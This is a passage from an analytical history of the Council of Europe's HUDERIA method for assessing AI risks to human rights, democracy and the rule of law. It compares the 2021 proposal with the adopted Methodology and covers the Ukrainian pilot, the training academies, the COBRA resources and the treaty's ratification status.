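Article 16 contains the general duty to assess, the first of Schneider's three tiers. A state can meet this duty without using HUDERIA, and using it does not guarantee that the state has met the duty, because the method is not a test of compliance.

### The proposal and the adopted text compared

In September 2024, two months before adoption, the CAI asked for a much shorter document. According to the Council of Europe's *11th Plenary Meeting* (2024), delegates wanted a core text of 20 to 25 pages, clearer language and detailed material in appendices. They also wanted the opening analysis reconciled with a threshold approach, and they wanted teams to ask whether a project should go ahead at all.

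The 2021 proposal was more than 300 pages long, and the Council of Europe's resulting *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) is 23. The committee dropped less than the difference in length suggests, because it left the detailed lists and questions for a later document, the HUDERIA Model.

| Element | 2021 proposal | Methodology of 2024 | Outcome |
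|---|---|---|---|
| Opening analysis | PCRA, a questionnaire on the system and its context | COBRA, which covers scoping, risk factors, possible impacts and triage | Kept, with a new name |
| Types of risk factor | Circumstantial or modifiable | Application, design and development, or deployment | Changed |
| Ranking of harms | Risk index number (RIN) | Scale, scope, reversibility and probability, combined as users choose | Changed |
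| Grounds for stopping | Prohibitive flags | Triage and "zero questions" | Changed |
| Stakeholder engagement | Expected even when the team finds no potential harms | The same process in five steps, but optional | Kept, with less force |
| Impact assessment | Open-ended review of harms with the people affected | Review of how harms could occur, then of the four variables | Largely kept |
| Mitigation and remedy | Plan to prevent or repair harms, with access to remedy | The same, as a separate element | Kept |
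| Repeated review | Throughout the system's life | Throughout the system's life | Kept |
| Assurance case | Fourth part of the framework | None | Dropped |
| Precautionary principle | Explicit, with worst-case assumptions about gravity | Not mentioned | Dropped |

The parts the Council of Europe kept are recognisably the Turing team's. The five steps of stakeholder engagement are analysing who is affected, reflecting on the project team's own position, setting objectives, choosing methods and carrying them out. Mitigation follows an order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the people affected to their earlier position or, failing that, compensate them. A benefits agency could correct a faulty rule before launch, have staff check doubtful cases, repay money it had wrongly withheld and compensate people for losses that repayment did not cover.

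#### Four variables without a formula

Replacing the score solved some of its problems. Assessors now consider reversibility from the start, whereas the Turing team had left it for later. Scope includes how many people are affected, how vulnerable they are and how long the harm lasts. Assessors consider these variables for each harm and each affected group, so they no longer have to use the same number of affected people for every harm a system could cause. They also consider whether a system could do more damage in combination with others like it.

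The Methodology allows numerical methods, risk matrices and purely qualitative judgement, and a team could still use the risk index number. The 2022 draft left the choice of formula to states, but the adopted text leaves it to the authorities "or, where applicable, the AI project teams", so an organisation might choose the method used to assess its own system.

The Methodology changed how severity is treated. The UN Guiding Principles put the most severe harms first, while the Methodology uses the relative probability and severity of the impacts together to guide the order of mitigation, without giving priority to either.

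#### Deciding whether to go ahead

In the Methodology, the team does the opening analysis, then sorts the system by risk (triage) and makes a first decision on whether anyone should build or use it. The Methodology has no equivalent of the prohibitive flags, which meant a team should stop.

The "zero questions" help with that decision. They cover whether AI suits the problem, whether existing methods would do better, whether the system would meet users' needs, and whether its effects would be fair across groups, as well as data, resources and the potential for misuse. Suppose a council wants software to prioritise requests for housing repairs. It would have to consider whether an ordinary waiting list with an emergency category would serve tenants as well, and what risk the software would add. The prohibitive flags did not prompt this comparison, which could stop a pointless project early.

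In answering the questions, teams also weigh a system's benefits, including social benefits beyond its main purpose, against its risks. This reverses the position that the Policy Development Group reached in May 2021 and CAHAI confirmed in December. A large benefit to many people might appear to excuse a serious violation of the rights of a few. The Council of Europe provides some protection against this by requiring teams to consider separately whether using the system is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But the text does not explain how to settle a conflict between the two tests.

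#### The missing parts

The loss of precaution matters most at triage, where a team may skip everything after the opening analysis if the impacts it has identified are "insignificant or unlikely". Read literally, this lets a team stop even when it has identified a catastrophic harm, provided the probability is low. Another passage suggests that teams consider grave harms to small numbers of people, and a careful team would do so here too. The Turing team's worst-case assumptions and its checks on low likelihood ratings were stricter. CAHAI's final recommendations had not mentioned the precautionary principle either, so the CAI did not have to decide to remove it.

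No published paper explains why the assurance case was dropped. The mitigation plan partly replaces it by recording the risks, the planned measures and the people responsible. For a benefits system, the plan could include testing for errors that affect women, but it would lack the assurance case's argument that the system treats women fairly.

### Flexibility and its price

The Council's main argument for flexibility is that national authorities know their own laws, institutions and politics best. It says they should therefore have a "margin of appreciation", a term from European human rights law for the leeway states have in how they meet their obligations. The committee also wanted a treaty that countries outside Europe could join. Hernández Ramos writes that agreement among such different countries required significant concessions.

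A second argument concerns duplication. At a side event in January 2023, speakers from Canada, the United States, the EU and several international organisations discussed their approaches to AI risk. Several delegations took this as a reason to be careful about how the frameworks would interact. CAHAI had already warned that assessments out of line with national rules would be "unjustifiably costly and burdensome". The Methodology is therefore meant to be compatible with other tools, including the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act. A company that already follows one of these can add only the parts of HUDERIA that it lacks. On its *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* web page, the Council acknowledges that other human rights methods exist, but argues that HUDERIA adds the Council's own legal standards,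 especially on democracy and the rule of law.

The drawback is that two organisations can both follow HUDERIA and reach results that nobody can compare. Suppose two police forces assess the same software on scales of 1 to 4. Both rate wrongful detention 4 for severity and 1 for probability, and delays in answering calls 2 for severity and 4 for probability. The first force multiplies the ratings, gets 4 for detention and 8 for delays, and deals with delays first. The second gives priority to severity and deals with detention first. HUDERIA allows both methods, but a reader who saw only the final rankings might think the forces had assessed different systems.

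Enforcement is weaker still. Users may change the order of the elements or use only some of them, and nobody has to submit an assessment to a regulator. Teams should publish their findings "where appropriate". CAHAI had recommended that public-sector rules cover registers of AI systems, which could include HUDERIA results, but the Methodology does not provide for such registers. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had asked for an outside body that could question assessments and impose consequences. The treaty requires states to have independent oversight of their compliance, but that oversight does not extend to an organisation's use of a voluntary method.

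The argument for flexibility is strongest for the formula, because the risk index number had real flaws and making 46 countries use it would have spread them. The argument is much less persuasive for consultation and publication. For example, a common form for reporting the four variables would have let outsiders compare assessments without forcing everyone to combine the numbers in the same way.

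### Who made HUDERIA

The Alan Turing Institute calls HUDERIA "Turing-developed", but the Council of Europe's published edition, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), names the CAI as its creator and credits the institute with "an original proposal". The Council's documents also differ on who asked for that proposal, with the outline of May 2022 naming CAHAI's Secretariat and the Methodology naming the Policy Development Group.

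The institute stayed involved after 2021, according to meeting reports. Leslie presented the draft with the Secretariat in January 2023. In September 2024 five Turing researchers presented a later version and the results of a pilot programme, and three of them returned for the meeting that adopted the Methodology. Two of the presenters, Leslie and Morgan Briggs, had worked on the primer. Christopher Burr does not appear in these reports. Schneider's paper and the leaked draft name the Secretariat as the drafter, and no public document shows who wrote which passages.

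"Turing-developed" is a fair description of the method's structure and much of its vocabulary, but it gives too little credit to the delegates. They decided that the method would have no legal force, and they asked for it to include the threshold approach and the question of whether to proceed.

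## Pilots, training and the first detailed tools (2024 to 2026)

The CAI tried HUDERIA on real cases before it adopted the Methodology. On 7 June 2023 the Secretariat invited members to take part in joint trials. Pak, one of the committee's legal and policy advisers, reports in the slide presentation *Introducing the HUDERIA* that seven states volunteered and five of them submitted an AI system for a test run. The trials took place in June and early July 2024. Pak does not name the states or report any results.

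The states tested a draft in which assessors looked at scale, scope and likelihood in the opening analysis, but considered reversibility, or whether a harm could be remedied, only when planning mitigation. The adopted text moved reversibility to the start. The Turing team presented the trial results in September 2024, at a meeting where delegates asked for a shorter and clearer document. Difficulties in the trials may have contributed to that request, though this is a guess.

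### Ukraine's pilot

More is known about a separate pilot in Ukraine, which the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation ran in 2024 and 2025. Leslie and Klymchuk, in *From Treaty to Practice*, describe how it worked. The ministry opened with a national webinar in September 2024, then paired each company with a mentor who had a legal focus and helped it through the HUDERIA process. The companies brought six kinds of product:

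- a platform that analyses video
- assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma
- a career planning tool
- a fitness app that uses computer vision
- a tool that fills in doctors' reports
- a platform for open-source intelligence, which means analysing publicly available information.

These products carry very different risks. A mistake in a doctor's report could lead to the wrong treatment, while a video platform could intrude on the privacy of everyone it films even if it works perfectly.

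The participants asked for a tool or guidance for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act alongside HUDERIA. They also asked for basic training in human rights, and the team responded with an introductory presentation. Finally, they wanted more concrete examples to help them judge how severe a risk was for each group of people. The request for examples supports the worry that organisations using HUDERIA will reach results that can't be compared. If companies with a mentor were unsure how to rate severity, companies without one will probably differ more in their ratings.

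In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the expert help available in its AI sandbox, a programme that supports start-ups as they develop their products. Officials from the relevant ministries, including those for health and education, work directly with the companies. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) for November, Ukraine's delegation told the CAI that this also helps regulators, who learn what difficulties companies face and can adjust policy. The ministry also plans to test AI tools for government in the sandbox.

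Leslie and Klymchuk call the pilot a "blueprint" and conclude that such assessments lead to better products. They report no measured effect on any of the six, and they do not describe a design that a company changed, a harm that a team caught in time or the hours the work took. Both had an interest in the outcome, since Leslie helped design the method and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister.

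The account of this small pilot is still useful evidence of where people get stuck, because promoters of a method have little reason to invent complaints about it. But the pilot cannot show whether a small company could complete HUDERIA without a mentor, or whether the people affected by its product would be any safer. In a better test, two teams would assess the same product separately and compare their severity ratings, and someone would check a year later which promised safeguards existed.

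According to the Council of Europe, its Directorate of Internal Oversight is still reviewing all the organisation's work on AI, including the treaty and HUDERIA. The directorate did not write HUDERIA, but it belongs to the same organisation. The review is mainly meant to advise the Council of Europe on how to position its AI work, so it may not examine what happened to individual systems.

### The HUDERIA Academy

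The Council launched a training programme, the HUDERIA Academy, in Strasbourg on 16 June 2025. About 90 people from justice ministries, ombudsperson institutions, data protection authorities, security services, national parliaments and other bodies attended the three-day event.

The core of the programme is a two-day exercise, described on the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Academy* page. Participants take one model case through four stages, in which they identify risks, map stakeholders, analyse the risks and plan mitigation. The organisation hosting or requesting the training proposes a subject, and the Council's Digital Development Unit and the Turing Institute write the case. The case must be close to the participants' own work but generic enough that nobody can identify it with a particular country.

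That rule makes it easier for officials to speak freely, since no government has to defend its own system. But model cases also leave out much of what makes assessment hard, such as a supplier that refuses to hand over test results or a minister who has already announced the launch date. The Academy can teach people the method, but it provides little evidence about how they will use it under pressure.

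The format has since spread to particular fields. In September 2025 Morgan Briggs of the Turing Institute helped present the method at a workshop on cybercrime in Bucharest, where participants examined risks from data collection, model behaviour and dealings between stakeholders. The institute and the OECD supported an Academy for health in Paris in September 2026, which had 30 participants. In November 2026 local and regional authorities from 18 European countries attended another Academy, according to the Council of Europe.

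The Council also wanted to hear from people who build AI systems. Straight after the first Academy, it held the HUDERIA Platform, a two-day meeting planned for 20 to 25 technical experts, as the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025) explains. A second meeting in February 2026 covered documentation, complaints procedures and a possible online tool. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) lists the topics but does not report what the experts thought of the method.

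### The COBRA resources

The first detailed questions to come after the Methodology support COBRA, its opening analysis. The CAI adopted these resources on 5 November 2025, and the Committee of Ministers approved them on 25 February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) sets them out in five lists.

| List | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Risk factors in the setting where the system will operate | Whether children are likely to use the system or feel its effects |
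| B | Risk factors in design and development | Whether something other than AI could meet the need |
| C | Risk factors in deployment | Whether the organisation has guarded against unintended uses |
| E | Areas of concern for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with examples of AI-related risks | Children, democracy and the rule of law each have an entry |
| F | Sectors, matched to the areas of concern in list E | A team can look up its sector and find which areas to consider |

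The gap in the lettering is deliberate. According to a footnote in the edition that the Council of Europe published in April 2026, the CAI considered including a resource D and left open the possibility of adding it later. The footnote does not include a description of D or the committee's reason for leaving it out, and D is not listed among the drafts that delegates examined in the reports of the May and November 2025 meetings.

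The Council describes the lists as illustrative. They are neither best practice nor minimum standards, so a regulator could not fault a company merely for skipping a question. States and companies can use individual questions in their own methods.

#### One question in two versions

The number of people affected shows how the Turing team's questionnaire changed. In both versions, a team imagines that the system has grown as planned and estimates how many people it would reach. In the PCRA, the answer fell into one of four bands, and each band added between 0.5 and 2 points to the risk index number (RIN) of every harm. COBRA has no bands or points. It counts people affected indirectly as well as directly, and illustrates four sizes with examples:

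- **Small:** a chatbot at a local charity with 60 employees, which gives survivors of domestic violence information about their rights and about shelters
- **Moderate:** a regional employment agency's tool for ranking about 10,000 job applicants a year
- **Large:** a health insurer's system for finding "at-risk" patients among about 1.2 million policyholders
- **Very large:** a government identity platform that controls access to social protection for more than 50 million people.

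The PCRA would have given the charity and the employment agency 0.5 each, and the insurer and the identity platform 2 each. The new examples separate systems that the old bands scored the same, but they leave a large gap between 10,000 and 1.2 million people, the range that the PCRA's two middle bands covered. A team whose system affects 200,000 people has to decide for itself whether that is moderate or large.

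The charity example is also faulty because it gives the number of staff, 60, but not the number of survivors, whose safety depends on the chatbot. The employment agency example raises a different problem, because 10,000 applicants a year could become 50,000 over five years. A separate question covers how long a system's effects might last, but a team still has to choose the period over which to count people.

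The new version better explains why the number of people affected matters. It points out that mass use can affect political processes and institutions, and directs teams to the entries on democracy and the rule of law. This partly addresses the weakness of using individual rights as proxies, since a team can consider the combined effect of many small intrusions. In the 2021 proposal, a system that could affect more than 100,000 people for ten years or longer might need an oversight board, but a large answer to the matching COBRA questions on scope has no automatic consequence.

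Two other questions improved. The PCRA flagged work in highly regulated sectors without a clear reason. The Council now explains that heavy regulation may be a sign that a sector has a high impact. Teams list the rules that apply and can use existing assessments as supporting evidence. The Council also kept the question about unproven techniques, but it now acknowledges that innovation often requires them and suggests safeguards such as independent expert review or a supervised trial.

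Those safeguards are in some tension with a request the EU delegation made in May 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) for that month, the delegation asked for lists A, B and C to deal strictly with assessing risks and leave mitigation for later, and for the questions to be clearer to non-experts. The committee accepted a plan to streamline the lists through an online workshop, with support from the Turing Institute. The adopted versions still contain some advice on mitigation. It would be hard to remove all of it without making the questions less useful, because a team that learns it has a problem will want to know what to do next.

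The European Commission was satisfied with the result. It told EU governments that the final text took proper account of its comments, and their delegates raised no reservations on 11 December 2025. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025) proposed that ministers authorise the Commission to endorse the resources on 20 January 2026. (The Council of the EU represents EU governments and is a different body from the Council of Europe.)

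### The tools still to come

The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. Its successor is the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), whose mandate runs until the end of 2027. Mario Hernández Ramos, who had chaired the CAI, became chair of the CDNET, and Thomas Schneider, who had proposed the three-tier plan in 2022, became vice-chair. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) set deadlines for five further parts of the HUDERIA Model.

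| Component | Deadline | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Context-based risk analysis and stakeholder engagement | End of 2026 | CDNET adopted the component on stakeholder engagement in October 2026 |
| 2. Roles and responsibilities during an AI project | End of 2026 | CDNET adopted it in October 2026 |
| 3. Guidelines for procurement | End of 2027 | A working group began meeting in June 2026 |
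| 4. Report on how HUDERIA fits with other frameworks | End of 2027 | A working group began meeting in June 2026 |
| 5. Templates and workflow | End of 2027 | CDNET put off the work in April 2026 until the other parts were further along |

CDNET met its first two deadlines. When members discussed the stakeholder guidance in April, they asked for more attention to people whom a system affects indirectly, and some thought the draft was too general and should focus on what is distinctive about AI. In discussing roles and responsibilities, they stressed that small and medium-sized companies had to be able to use HUDERIA, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026).

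The order of work makes sense for drafting but is less helpful for users. The templates come last, although they could give organisations a common way to report their results and make assessments somewhat easier to compare. Ukraine's companies will also have to wait for the report on other frameworks, the component closest to their request for help with the AI Act.

CDNET must also set up an online collection of HUDERIA cases by 30 June 2027, in coordination with the OECD. Its terms of reference list "successful use cases" in the public sector as an example of what to include. A collection of successes alone would teach users little about where the method fails. There is little evidence of wider use so far. Several organisations that applied to observe CDNET's work mentioned using HUDERIA or drawing inspiration from it, but applicants had an obvious reason to mention it.

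### The treaty's slow start

The European Union ratified the Framework Convention on 15 May 2026. It was the only party to have done so by mid-June, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Radio Moldova reported that the treaty enters into force about three months after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The Council's news announcements up to 24 November 2026 include no further ratifications, so the treaty appears not to be in force.

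Signatures have come faster, with Albania becoming the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. Fifteen of the 21 are Council member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately.

Some signatories have already declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them directly, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen the looser option of "other appropriate measures". Even after the treaty binds Ukraine, companies like those in its pilot will be free to ignore HUDERIA unless national law requires them to use it.

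### The institute's current role

David Leslie now writes as a professor at Queen Mary University of London. He and Klymchuk credit researchers at both the university and the Turing Institute with developing HUDERIA. In April 2026 Leslie was an invited expert who advised CDNET on stakeholder engagement, roles and procurement. Morgan Briggs still represented the institute when she reported on the Bucharest workshop in November 2025.

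Other specialists have taken over part of the work. In November 2024, Leslie, Briggs and their Turing colleague Semeli Hadjiloizou presented a possible website for HUDERIA, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024). A year later, two other invited experts, Jordi Ascensi and Murielle Popa-Fabre, presented ideas for an online tool. Both had also been trainers at the first Academy, and Ascensi advises CDNET on how HUDERIA fits with other frameworks.

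The institute was still supporting the training in September 2026, when it helped with the health Academy. The Council's meeting reports include no staff numbers or budgets, so it is unclear whether changes at the institute have reduced its part in the work or the Council wanted a wider group of advisers.
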